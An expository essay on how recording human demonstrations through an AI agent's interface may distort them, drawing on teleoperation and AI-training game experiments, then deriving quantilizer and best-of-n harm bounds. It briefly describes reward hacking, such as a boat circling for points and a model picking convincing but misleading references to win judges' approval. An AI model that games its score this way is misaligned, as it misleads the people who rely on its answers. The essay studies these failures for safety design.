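The higher speeds could mean that remote drivers accepted more risk, misjudged their speed from a video image, or had less control over the vehicle. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload in Simulated Teledriving of a Vehicle* (Musicant, Botzer and Richmond-Hacham, 2024) gives a reason not to equate speed with recklessness. In the study, 148 people remotely drove a simulated vehicle with a camera either at a driver's eye level or on the roof. With the roof camera, people finished most tasks faster and reported less frustration, but they didn't collide more often and were no more likely to brake hard.

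Someone who can see more may be able to work faster without taking more risk. An employee who deletes forty files in a minute may be relying on the dates listed beside them. If she takes ten minutes to delete them at the agent's prompt, she isn't necessarily being more careful.

Remote operators' descriptions fit the risk explanation better. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that they may feel detached or perceive less risk than there is. Some have said that remote driving feels like a game, even though a crash would hurt the people at the scene. These remarks raise the possibility that distance weakens operators' sense of responsibility as well as their view of the road, though they don't establish how operators actually drive.

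### The moral buffer

Cummings calls this possibility a moral buffer. A screen or an automated recommendation stands between a person and the consequences of her action, which lets her distance herself ethically from what she does. Cummings attributes this partly to the affected people being out of sight and partly to the computer seeming to share the decision.

Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s as evidence for the effect of distance. Participants in those experiments believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 35% refused to continue when the other person was in a remote place, compared with 70% when the person was in sight. The 70% figure comes from a version in which participants also had to hold the person's hand on a shock plate, so sight wasn't the only difference. Cummings also cites the military historian Dave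 Grossman, who reports that soldiers have almost never refused to fire from a distance but have often refused in hand-to-hand combat.

One of Cummings's examples of a shared decision is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who follows its recommendation can feel that the computer decided to end life support. In a study Cummings cites, interviews with 29 computer science students suggested that even people who know computers well hold them partly responsible for errors. Research on "social loafing" finds that people also feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and Cummings suggests that an interface can act as one more member of that group. Citibank's three approvers may each have relied a little on the other two and on the software, though their shared misunderstanding is enough to explain the error.

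Cummings builds this argument on other people's research and doesn't test it. Most of the examples involve killing or injuring someone, sometimes under orders. There is little reason to expect distance to change how careful the employee is on the server, because the colleague whose file might disappear is just as far away when the employee uses her file manager. Sharing the decision with a computer could more plausibly have an effect, because at the agent's prompt she sends a request and other software does the deleting. If the task also reaches her as a message meant for a model, she may begin to feel like one part of a system that someone else is responsible for.

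People can still be affected by what happens at a distance, however. Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, studied 114 people who acted as remote drivers in simulators and 18 who drove a real vehicle remotely. In the simulators, cars pulled out without warning and a child ran into the road from behind a bus. Some people remained uneasy afterwards, and the child upset some so much that they missed the next event.

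Jernberg and Andersson speculate that a real child would affect operators more, especially since a remote driver could watch the aftermath of a collision but couldn't get out and help. The study didn't compare the operators with drivers inside a car, so they may still have been less affected than they would have been on the road. Their distress shows that people can react strongly to events on a screen, but because they never caused the dangerous situations, it doesn't show how responsible they would have felt for their own errors.

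Responsibility may depend more on having to answer for the outcome than on distance. In an experiment that Cummings describes, people flew simulated aircraft with automated help. Those who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from trusting the automation too much and performed better overall. An employee who deletes a colleague's file will probably have to explain why to that colleague, but someone recording a demonstration may have nobody to explain it to, even if the screen looks the same.

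### Beginners

Unfamiliar controls can also make people more careful. Someone who doesn't trust her commands may list the folder again after each deletion, or read a file she would normally recognise by its icon. She has to concentrate, which should prevent the slips that come with routine. Her recordings could then contain more checking than her ordinary work.

Extra effort doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports that remote drivers with less than 200 km of experience had significantly more interventions, often because they braked late before traffic signs. As drivers became more familiar with the system, they learned to anticipate other road users better and drove more defensively.

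One participant in Jernberg and Andersson's study became more careful within a single session. After meeting the same hazards on earlier laps, this driver felt invisible to the other cars and braked wherever one might appear. An employee who loses a file while working at the agent's prompt might similarly start checking everything. Practice can therefore make people more careful as well as less, and how careful they are in the recordings will depend on what happened to go wrong while they were learning.

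Telling people that their controls are worse may change their behavior less than expected. In one of the simulator experiments, half of the 52 participants knew exactly how much delay they were driving with and half did not. Both groups adapted their driving to the same extent but explained it differently. People who knew about the delay credited their own ability to adapt, while the others blamed tiredness or stiff controls, or thought they had learned the route.

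### When nothing can go wrong

Few companies would let someone practise permanent deletion on a live server. The obvious alternative is a sandbox, an isolated copy that the company can throw away afterwards. But if the operator knows that the files are only copies, she loses her main reason to be careful with them.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a check costs c minutes, that it has a probability p of revealing a problem, and that missing the problem would cost L minutes of work. On average, the check saves time if

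p × L > c

Suppose p is 20% in each of these cases, and a check takes 2 minutes in the file manager and 10 minutes at the agent's prompt.

| What is at stake | Average loss that a check prevents | Worth 2 minutes? | Worth 10 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last good backup, on the live server (L = 3,000) | 600 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| An installer that someone may need, on the live server (L = 20) | 4 minutes | Yes | No |
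| Either file, in a sandbox (L = 0) | None | No | No |

By this reasoning, a slow interface alone would lead people to skip small checks but keep the important ones, while a sandbox would remove the reason for both. But people don't always reason this way. A conscientious employee might check a copied backup out of habit.

The drivers kept using their mirrors in a simulator, which suggests that such habits can be strong. But a simulator has a mirror in the usual place, and looking at it takes no more effort than on the road. The employee may habitually glance at the names and dates while she drags files to the trash. At the agent's prompt, she would have to type a series of commands to see them, which is harder to do out of habit.

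None of the driving experiments had people operate an AI agent's tools, so they can't show how much less checking people would do with those tools. In Gemonet and colleagues' experiment, using a simulator changed the vehicle as well as the consequences, so it's difficult to say how much of the difference came from knowing that the danger wasn't real.

A sandbox may also encourage people to experiment. The employee could delete a folder of old logs to see whether any program reported an error, which might be the quickest way to learn which logs the server needs. If one did, the company could restore the copy in a minute. Deleting the folder would be sensible in the sandbox, but the recording would contain the same `delete_file` calls as a reckless deletion on the live server, and an agent that imitated them might do so on the live server.

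## Do people act differently because they are teaching a machine?

An operator usually knows that a model will learn from her session. Even with real files and controls she knows well, she might check a backup she would normally skip because she doesn't want the model to learn her shortcuts. Researchers have tested the effect of this knowledge with bargaining games in which the purpose of the session changes but the screen and choices stay almost the same.

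### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, made every participant a responder. Each played 24 rounds, each with $10 to split, half with a partner labelled human and half with one labelled AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. They told 110 players that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and reminded them in every round with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 players heard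 nothing about training.

Players who were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than other players did, but treated fair offers much the same. Labelling the partner as human or AI made no detectable difference. However, the trainers may have been trying to earn more money, since an AI that had learned not to make low offers would be a more profitable partner in the later session, where the bonus rate was three times as high.

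A second experiment tested this by adding people who couldn't benefit from the training. The researchers told 127 players that they would face the AI they trained, told another 107 that only other people would face it, and told a further 101 nothing about training. Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed players did, with no detectable difference between the two training groups. The trainers also rejected more fair offers, apparently because they were less willing to accept $4.

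The test statistics imply a moderate effect. In the first experiment, the two groups' acceptance of unfair offers differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary. In the second experiment, the trainers differed from the uninformed players by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

However, rejecting unfair offers cost players little, because their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. If each amount came up equally often, a player who rejected every unfair offer gave up an average of five cents.

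*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university. People again changed their choices to teach an AI proposer to be fair, whether or not they could benefit directly.

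The researchers then invited people to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, though a wish to be consistent with earlier choices could also explain it.

If habits from the demonstrations lasted, the server recordings would be harder to interpret. After a week of demonstrations, the employee might keep checking backups in her own file manager. If the company observed her ordinary work only after that week, her work would match the recordings, partly because making them had changed how she worked.

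### Is the change deliberate?

The researchers didn't ask players why they rejected offers. Kool suggests in WashU's account that they may not have been thinking about the future at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

In the 2023 experiments, the players who were training an AI may instead have acted differently because the webcam picture, which only they saw, made them feel watched. The two causes would also be hard to separate in a real recording session, because an operator knows both that software is capturing her actions and that a model will learn from them.

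*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined whether people deliberate when they train an AI. In three experiments, the researchers told some players that their choices to accept or reject offers would train an AI, which would later respond to offers from the players themselves or from other participants. A calculating player would accept low offers, both for the immediate payment and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Players rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers infer that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

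The choices don't settle the question, because someone could think carefully and still decide that an AI should refuse a bad deal. But this version is closer to a demonstration than the earlier ones. An AI proposer learns from how people react to its offers, whereas an AI responder learns to make the same kind of choice the person made. An employee at the agent's prompt is teaching it in the second way, so if she rejects a shortcut on principle, the agent learns to reject it too.

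### One contributor among many

People don't necessarily behave better when they know a model will learn from them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied people who all knew they were training an algorithm but had different amounts of influence over it.

The experiment was a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split the points and the other has no say. Each dictator chose between two splits in 30 rounds, and one round, picked at random, counted for payment. A standard machine-learning program then used the recorded choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and that prediction also determined real payments. The last column of the table covers only the rounds in which the dictator's better option was worse for the partner.

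| Whose choices trained the algorithm, and whom its decision affected | Dictators | Selfish choices, all rounds | Selfish choices, when interests conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone, for the dictator's own pair | 34 | 70% | 66% |
| The dictator's alone, for a different pair | 30 | 71% | 69% |
| The dictator's and one other person's, for both their pairs | 34 | 77% | 80% |
| The dictator's and 99 other people's, for the dictator's own pair | 29 | 79% | 80% |

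People chose selfishly more often when they shared responsibility for training the algorithm. Sharing it with one other person had about as much effect as sharing it with 99. Money doesn't seem to explain this, because dictators whose algorithm would decide only for strangers behaved much like dictators whose algorithm would decide for the dictators themselves. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about 30 dictators. The published version of the study, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), also attributes the change to diluted responsibility.

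Most large collections of demonstrations have many contributors. WebGPT had 56 contractors, and any of them could reasonably have thought that one hasty answer would hardly affect the model. An employee who records the only demonstrations for her own office's server has less reason to think that.

A companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), tested whether people act more generously when the algorithm they train also affects future players. Dictators who were told about this effect chose selfishly 71% of the time, almost the same as the 70% in what appears to be the same baseline group as in the table. When they also received half of what the future dictator earned from the algorithm's decision, the figure was 73%.

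The share of selfish choices fell to 59% only when each dictator had a 50% chance of receiving half of the future partner's payment instead of half of the future dictator's. This risk gave them some financial reason to be generous, but not enough to explain the drop. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that a purely selfish player would still have chosen the selfish option in 80% of rounds.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ultimatum-game results, because the two groups of researchers made different comparisons. Treiman, Ho and Kool compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who didn't. All of Klockmann and colleagues' dictators knew, so any effect of that knowledge was already present in the baseline. Both groups of researchers found that people behaved about the same whether they were training an algorithm for themselves or for strangers.

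For the company, the 59% figure suggests that it matters whether demonstrators will be affected by the agent they train. Unlike a freelance contractor, an employee whose own files will be on the server has a personal reason to demonstrate caution.

### Showing and doing

Teaching can also change how people do a task when fairness and generosity aren't at issue. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of tying a shoe. A parent showing a child how to do it slows down, exaggerates the movements and repeats the important ones. The parent wants both to get the shoe tied and to help the child understand how to tie one.

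An earlier paper from the same group of researchers includes a formula for this difference. The demonstrator imagines an observer who sees the route she takes through a task and tries to infer her goal, on the assumption that she is simply doing the task. She then favours routes that would lead the observer to the right answer:

P(route | goal, when showing) ∝ P(goal | route)^α

α sets how strongly the employee favours the most informative route. Suppose she leaves one file alone because it belongs to a colleague. The file is also recent, so an observer might think she left it alone for that reason. She could make her reason clearer by opening the file first, which reveals the colleague's name. The table uses invented figures for ordinary work, assumes that the observer initially thinks both reasons are equally likely, and sets α to 1.

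| | Opens the file first | Leaves it unopened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, if she is sparing colleagues' files | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary work, if she is sparing recent files | 2% | 98% |
| Observer's confidence that she is sparing colleagues' files | 83% | 48% |
| Her behaviour when showing that she spares colleagues' files | 64% | 36% |

She keeps the file for the same reason in both settings, but she opens it more than six times as often when she is teaching.

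*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people act differently when they are teaching. Fifty-nine people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some simply had to reach the correct goal and earned a bonus each time they did. Others had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

One goal was in the lower right of the grid and another was above it. A player could reach the upper goal equally well by going right and then up, or up and then right, but going right first made it look as though the player wanted the lower goal. For the two goals where the route could make this kind of difference, people showing the task took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it.

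A second experiment, with 58 people, made the detours more obvious. Players crossed a grid where some tile colours lost them points and others were safe. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes went back and forth over a boundary to show that both sides were safe. Some routes were longer than 25 steps.

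Whether this helps a machine depends on how it learns. Ho and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal behind a person's actions, benefited from the routes people took when teaching, even though the method assumed they were only doing the task. Behaviour cloning would copy the detours themselves, so the agent could cross the boundary several times even with no observer to teach.

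On the server, though, showing could help even an agent that only copies what people do. If the employee opens the file instead of relying on her memory, the agent can learn to look for a name. But the recording then no longer reflects how often people open files in their ordinary work.

Ho and colleagues' players were teaching another person. Operators may demonstrate differently for a model, especially if they don't know how it learns. They might add extra steps to explain the task if they imagine an attentive student, but not if they think the model simply records what they do.

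### Pay, instructions and help

In the first of these grid experiments, the researchers changed the instructions and the bonus together, so either could have encouraged people to demonstrate the task instead of just doing it. Operators also receive their pay and instructions together, and both can affect what they demonstrate.

None of the game experiments compared hourly pay with pay per item, but pay per item can reward operators for skipping checks. Suppose a company pays $5 for each cleared folder, and clearing one takes 10 minutes, or 20 if the operator checks the newest backup first. An operator earns $30 an hour by skipping the check and $15 by making it. Hourly pay, which WebGPT's contractors received, removes this difference. But operators again have a reason to skip the check if the company tracks how many folders each person clears and drops the slowest.

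Speed is a particularly poor measure to reward when the slower decisions are the more considerate ones. In an exploratory analysis, Klockmann and colleagues timed the dictators who shared in a future pair's earnings. Those who might receive the partner's payment from that pair averaged 13.9 seconds per decision and chose selfishly 59% of the time. Those who were certain to receive the dictator's payment averaged 9.9 seconds and chose selfishly 73% of the time. A manager who kept only the fastest workers could easily have kept the more selfish ones. Both averages include a three-second wait that the researchers imposed to stop people from clicking straight through.

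Written instructions can change how operators behave. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell players how the AI would learn, and they expect that people would adapt if they knew. For example, players might punish low offers more often if they heard that the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings. On the server, an instruction to check the newest backup every time might produce a check in every recording. The company would then learn that its operators follow instructions, but not how often they check without being told. If it only wanted an agent that always checks, it could give the agent that instruction directly.

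The choice of operators matters too. Across all versions of their companion study, Klockmann and colleagues found that studying economics was the only personal characteristic significantly related to how often people chose selfishly. This single result comes from a few student dictators and could be a coincidence. But a company that recruits from one profession, or keeps only the people who pass a trial, should expect its demonstrations to reflect that group's habits. A trial that rewards following the instruction document would also tend to remove people who use their own judgement when the document seems wrong.

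Help from AI creates a different problem, because the operator may not be the one deciding. Suppose half of all operators would check the backup on their own, but 40 out of 100 ask a chatbot, which tells them that checking is unnecessary. If they all follow the advice, only 30 of the 100 recordings will contain a check. The 40 recordings will also share the same omission, because those operators relied on the same answer. The company couldn't find these cases in its data, because if an operator consults a chatbot on her phone, the agent's interface records only the calls she types.

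### Would idealised behaviour be a better model?

This is arguably not a defect. If people become fairer and more careful because a machine is learning from them, they give it a better example than their ordinary behaviour would. Few companies want an agent that skips as many backup checks as their staff do when they are busy. In WashU's account, Treiman calls the motivation to train AI for fairness "encouraging", but adds that other people might have different agendas.

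Those agendas can be malicious. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist and sexist, and Microsoft had to shut the account down within 16 hours. Even well-meaning teachers disagree about what is ideal. People who want kidneys allocated fairly may still differ over how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency.

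A harder case is one where a person's ideal differs from what she would do if she had to live with the result. Suppose someone teaches an AI responder to reject $2 out of $10. Rejecting it costs her a few cents at most and makes a point about fairness. A company then uses the AI to negotiate for a man who needs rent money, and the other side offers him $2,000 out of $10,000. If the AI does as it was taught, it rejects the offer and he gets nothing. He might well have accepted, and so might the person who taught the AI if she were in his place. Treiman and colleagues cite evidence that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher.

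People show a similar gap between ideal and conduct with self-driving cars. Klockmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people favoured cars that minimise total harm, but only when they weren't the driver. The dictators in their own experiment, however, were about as selfish when training an algorithm for strangers as when training one for themselves. Whether the gap appears therefore depends on the decision, so a company can't assume it either way.

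On the server, the ideal behavior the employee demonstrates could be too cautious. While teaching, she might read every log before deleting it. But if the disk were ten minutes from full and she had to keep the company's website running, she would delete the largest old logs first and explain herself later. An agent that had learned only from her lessons might try to read every log in the same emergency, and the website could go down before it freed enough space.

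An idealized demonstration could also be too bold. Suppose company policy is to delete anything older than 90 days. In her ordinary work, the employee leaves one old folder alone every spring because the accountants always come looking for it. When teaching an agent, she might delete that folder too, because she thinks the agent should learn the official rule or because she is embarrassed to show the exception. The recording would then miss the kind of unwritten knowledge that was one reason for the company to record people.

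## Must the record match ordinary behaviour for a quantilizer to be safe?

A quantilizer can be safe even if the people in its record behaved quite differently from people using their usual tools. Taylor's limit on its expected harm depends on how much harm the base distribution would cause by itself, whoever or whatever produced that distribution. Ordinary behaviour matters because it is usually the main reason to believe this harm is small.

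### The bound

Let D(a) be the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The base probabilities of the actions that the quantilizer keeps add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make them add up to 1. An action at the cut-off may get less than its full share, and everything below gets nothing. As Carey states it, every action therefore satisfies

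Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

In the example with ten ways to clear the server, each way had a base probability of 10%. With q = 0.2, the top two rose to 50% each, a fivefold increase, which is the largest that this q allows.

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, meaning the harm that the utility function may fail to count. Because cost is never negative, multiplying both sides by it preserves the inequality. Adding up over all actions gives

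Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, which means at most 10 times at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that the base distribution rarely leads to harm. The derivation doesn't require the base distribution to be human.

Many other ways of mixing imitation with optimization lack such a limit. Carey points out that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behaviour tends to settle on one action. If people almost never take that action, their good record provides almost no evidence about how harmful it is.

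The bound covers one selection, so it matters what counts as an action. Suppose that three servers each hold a copy of the same file, and on each server one person in ten deletes it. If these choices are independent, all three copies disappear one time in 1,000. A quantilizer that chose one plan for all three servers, with q = 0.1, could raise this to at most one time in 100. If it made a separate selection on each server, again with q = 0.1, the multiplier would be 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, and it could delete all three copies every time.

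An agent's interface makes this error easy to make because it divides the work into separate calls. A quantilizer that selected at each of 40 calls would have a multiplier of 10⁴⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. It needs to select among complete sessions. Even then, harm can build up across sessions, and MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

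### Why anyone would believe the harm is small

Suppose 1,000 employees each clear a server once a week for 20 years, for a total of about a million sessions. If an employee lost the last good copy of something important in only one of those sessions, the harm rate would be roughly 1 in 1,000,000. A quantilizer based on their behaviour, with q = 0.01, would then cause such a loss in at most 1 session in 10,000.

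Now suppose people working through the agent's interface cause the same loss once in 10,000 sessions. The quantilizer's limit rises to 1 in 100. The bound still holds, but a company that relied on the employees' 20-year record would believe its agent was 100 times safer than the bound guarantees.

Someone watching the operators might not notice the difference. If such a loss occurred in 1 of every 10,000 demonstrations, a team that collected 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

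Harm can also go unnoticed in a good safety record when benefits offset it. Suppose that in one session out of 1,000, an employee deletes something that takes 100 hours to rebuild, while in one session out of 100 she notices a failing disk and saves 20 hours. On average, she loses the company 0.1 hours per session and saves it 0.2, so her work looks beneficial overall. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the average loss to as much as 10 hours per session. The savings might disappear, because people who stop to look at the disk finish later and score worse.

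In Carey's analysis, if the utility function can miss benefits as well as harms, and neither has a limit, plain copying is the only strategy with any guarantee. A company that knows only the net result of its employees' work therefore can't use that figure in the bound. It needs to know how much harm they do before subtracting the benefits.

A company could measure harm directly instead of relying on ordinary behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. The method starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the user already knows to be safe, and records how often that policy breaks a stated constraint. It uses those observations to limit how much more likely a new policy can make any action than the safe policy does. This keeps the expected rate of violations below a level the user sets.

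This works when someone can recognise a violation, such as a false medical claim or a protein that a laboratory can't produce. The company could also count lost backups. But a quantilizer is most useful against harms that nobody thought to list, and nobody can count those in a test. Prinster and colleagues also take the safety of the starting policy as given, "from past experience". The company's past experience is with a file manager, so it needs some way to apply that experience to the agent's interface.

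### Carrying a safety record across

Let O(a) be the probability of an action in ordinary behaviour and R(a) its probability in the record. Suppose that no action is more than k times as likely in the record as in ordinary behaviour. Then R(a) ≤ k × O(a) for every action, and the same multiplication by cost gives

expected cost of the record ≤ k × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

If the quantilizer uses the record as its base distribution, the two limits combine:

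expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (k/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

With k = 3 and q = 0.01, an ordinary harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 limits the quantilizer's harm rate to 3 in 10,000. That may be acceptable, so the record doesn't have to match ordinary behaviour exactly. The company could also cancel the effect of k by raising q to 0.03, but the quantilizer would then select less strictly. In Carey's hopping task, only the strictest quantilizer clearly improved on plain copying, so a designer may not be able to raise q much.

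The largest proportional increase determines k, even if most behaviour stays the same. In the server example, k was 2 when awkward checking doubled unchecked deletion from 10% to 20%. It was 1.25 when two methods were unavailable and people used the others instead. Discarding low-scoring runs raised the remaining shares from 10% to about 14%, so k was about 1.43.

Some increases are harmless. The employee who opened a colleague's file in 64% of her lessons but 10% of her ordinary sessions has a k of 6.4 for that action. Reading the file does no damage, so a team could reasonably leave it out and calculate k only for actions that might do damage. But someone would then have to decide which actions are harmless, and a quantilizer was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

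For some slips, no finite k is large enough. In the file manager, the employee can drag files only from a folder she has opened. At the agent's prompt, she types the file's full location, so one wrong character can delete a file in a folder she has never seen. That action has zero probability in her ordinary work, and any multiple of zero is still zero. The 20 years of safe work therefore provide no information about this slip.

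A company can handle such slips with a separate term. If they occur in a share ε of recorded sessions and none does more harm than L, the limit becomes

(k × expected cost of ordinary behaviour + ε × L) / q

For example, suppose each serious loss counts as 1, so that L = 1, and the ordinary rate is 1 in 1,000,000, with k = 2, ε = 1 in 100,000 and q = 0.01. The first term is then 2 in 10,000 and the second is 10 in 10,000. Most of the possible harm comes from a slip that people never make at the file manager, and we can learn how common it is only from experience with the agent's interface.

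These formulas also assume that an action does the same amount of harm in ordinary work as at the agent's prompt, which is false for deletion. Suppose that one time in 200, the employee drags to the trash a file that someone still needs. A colleague complains, she restores it, and they lose two minutes. If she deletes the wrong file just as often at the agent's prompt, k is 1, but each error destroys a file that might take 20 hours to recreate. The expected loss of time is 600 times higher, even though her choices match perfectly.

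For this task, a record in which people had become more careful would be better than one that matched ordinary behaviour, because the company would want the operator to check more when the trash folder is missing.

### Which errors selection keeps

The bound describes the worst case. The actual harm depends on where the harmful sessions fall in the ranking.

Clumsy sessions tend to score near the bottom. An operator who mistypes several commands, lists the wrong folder and gives up after 20 minutes frees little space per minute, so the quantilizer drops her session. A record can therefore contain many clumsy sessions without making a strict quantilizer clumsy. Careless shortcuts are a bigger problem because skipping a precaution saves time, which raises the score.

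Suppose 2% of recorded sessions skip the backup check and therefore score highest. As in the earlier example, the newest backup is broken one time in five, so a fifth of the unchecked deletions destroy the last good copy and none of the checked ones do.

| q | Sessions that skip the check | Sessions that destroy the last good copy | Limit given by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain copying) | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
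| 0.5 | 4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 20% | 40% |

At q = 0.02, the quantilizer copies only the careless sessions. It causes 50 times as much harm as the people it learned from, which is the most the bound allows. Making q smaller doesn't change this, because every session in the top 2% is already careless.

The interface can cause this even if it doesn't change how often people skip the check. In the file manager, the check might add one minute to a 20-minute job. Some people work faster than others, so careful and careless sessions would be mixed throughout the ranking, and the top 2% would include many careful sessions. At the agent's prompt, the check might add ten minutes, which would push nearly all the careful sessions below the careless ones. The value of k would still be 1 and the bound would be the same, but the actual harm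 would be much closer to that bound.

A slip can also score well if the utility function rewards its result. A GitLab engineer removed about 300 GB from the wrong database server in a second or two, and a utility function that measured gigabytes freed per minute would rank that session among the best. A company can't assume that selection will remove accidents unless it has checked how its score treats them.

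*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose measured reward is sometimes wrong, such as a boat in a racing game that circles a lagoon collecting points and never finishes the race. It shows that a quantilizing agent can be more robust to such errors when the situations that truly deserve a high reward far outnumber those that receive one in error. The server record does not meet this condition at q = 0.02, where every top-scoring session got its score because of the missing check.

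The company could move careless sessions down the ranking by subtracting points for skipping the check, but that works only for shortcuts someone has thought of. For the others, the design depends on an assumption given in Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019), that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes she often makes herself. An interface that makes checking tedious makes this assumption less likely to hold. It gives operators a new bad habit, and the person who wrote the utility function may have had no reason to penalise it, having watched people work only in the file manager.

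### WebGPT as an approximate quantilizer

WebGPT gives a realistic scale for these calculations. The best version that Nakano and colleagues tested used best-of-n sampling, keeping the highest-ranked of 64 answers. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n sampling as a simpler method that is almost as good as a quantilizer.

Best-of-64 can return an answer only if that answer appears among the 64 samples. The chance of its appearing is at most 64 times its chance on a single draw, so harm is limited because no answer becomes more than 64 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same multiplier, but it always draws from the top 1/64 of the distribution, while the best of 64 random answers falls in that range only about 63% of the time.

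*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a general formula for how far best-of-n departs from its base distribution. In the limit where the measure of departure depends only on the largest increase in probability, the formula gives the same factor of n.

Selection improved WebGPT's answers. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the copied model 68% of the time. But Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that judges will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. Choosing such references is the research equivalent of skipping the backup check. If one answer in 64 relied on a convincing but misleading quotation and scored highest for it, best-of-64 would return such an answer about 63% of the time.

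Generating more answers can make this worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the quality of best-of-n answers eventually falls as n grows if the scoring model is imperfect. In one of their tests, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the score kept rising. Developers widely use best-of-n in training leading models, so the problem isn't confined to proposed designs.

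How much could WebGPT's record prove about rare harm? Suppose, for illustration, that none of its 6,209 demonstrations involved a serious harm and that each was an independent sample. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^6209. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the data leave reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6209) ≈ 0.048%

This is the upper 95% confidence limit, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of demonstrations. Multiplying by 64 gives a limit of about 3.1%. After some 1,550 hours of flawless human work, the company could say only that its agent would cause serious harm in at most about 1 session in 32.

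To support a harm rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the company would need about 3 million demonstrations without serious harm. At WebGPT's average of 15 minutes each, these would take 750,000 hours. Ordinary behaviour is attractive as evidence because people have already done the work.

Even the 3% figure is too optimistic, since the demonstrations weren't independent. The behaviour cloning guarantee in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes independent demonstrations from one unchanging expert. WebGPT's 56 contractors did very unequal shares of the work and presumably changed how they worked as they gained practice.

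In the extreme case, each contractor either has a harmful habit and shows it, or doesn't have it. The data then contain 56 chances to find the habit instead of 6,209. If nobody shows it, up to about 5% of similar people could still have it. Multiplying 5% by 64 gives more than 100%, so the bound would no longer rule anything out.

This matters most if the company wants to hire new contractors or make a claim about people in general. If it only wants to copy these 56 people, many sessions from each are good evidence of how that person works. But one person's sessions may all depend on the same luck. An operator who wrongly believes that software tests the backups every night could safely delete old backups 600 times in a month when every backup happened to work. Those 600 sessions wouldn't show the harm her belief would cause in a month when one was broken.

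In a survey, Nakano and colleagues asked experienced contractors whether they had found any shortcuts that let them work faster. The published results include the contractors' ratings of the job but not their answers to this question. Those answers would be among the most useful things to know about the record for a quantilizer, because one person's shortcut could appear in hundreds of demonstrations and raise their scores.

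### Errors in the copy

The calculations so far treat the record as the base distribution. In practice, a quantilizer samples from a model trained on the record, and the model can do things that no operator did. Carey gives this gap as one reason theoretical guarantees may not hold in experiments.

Behaviour cloning penalises a model for giving too little probability to what people did, so it does little to stop the model from giving a small probability to actions that nobody took. Suppose a model copies the operators perfectly except that it moves 0.1% of its probability to a destructive action that none of them took. Its average penalty rises by only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, which an engineer would hardly notice. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then take that action up to 10% of the time if the action scored well.

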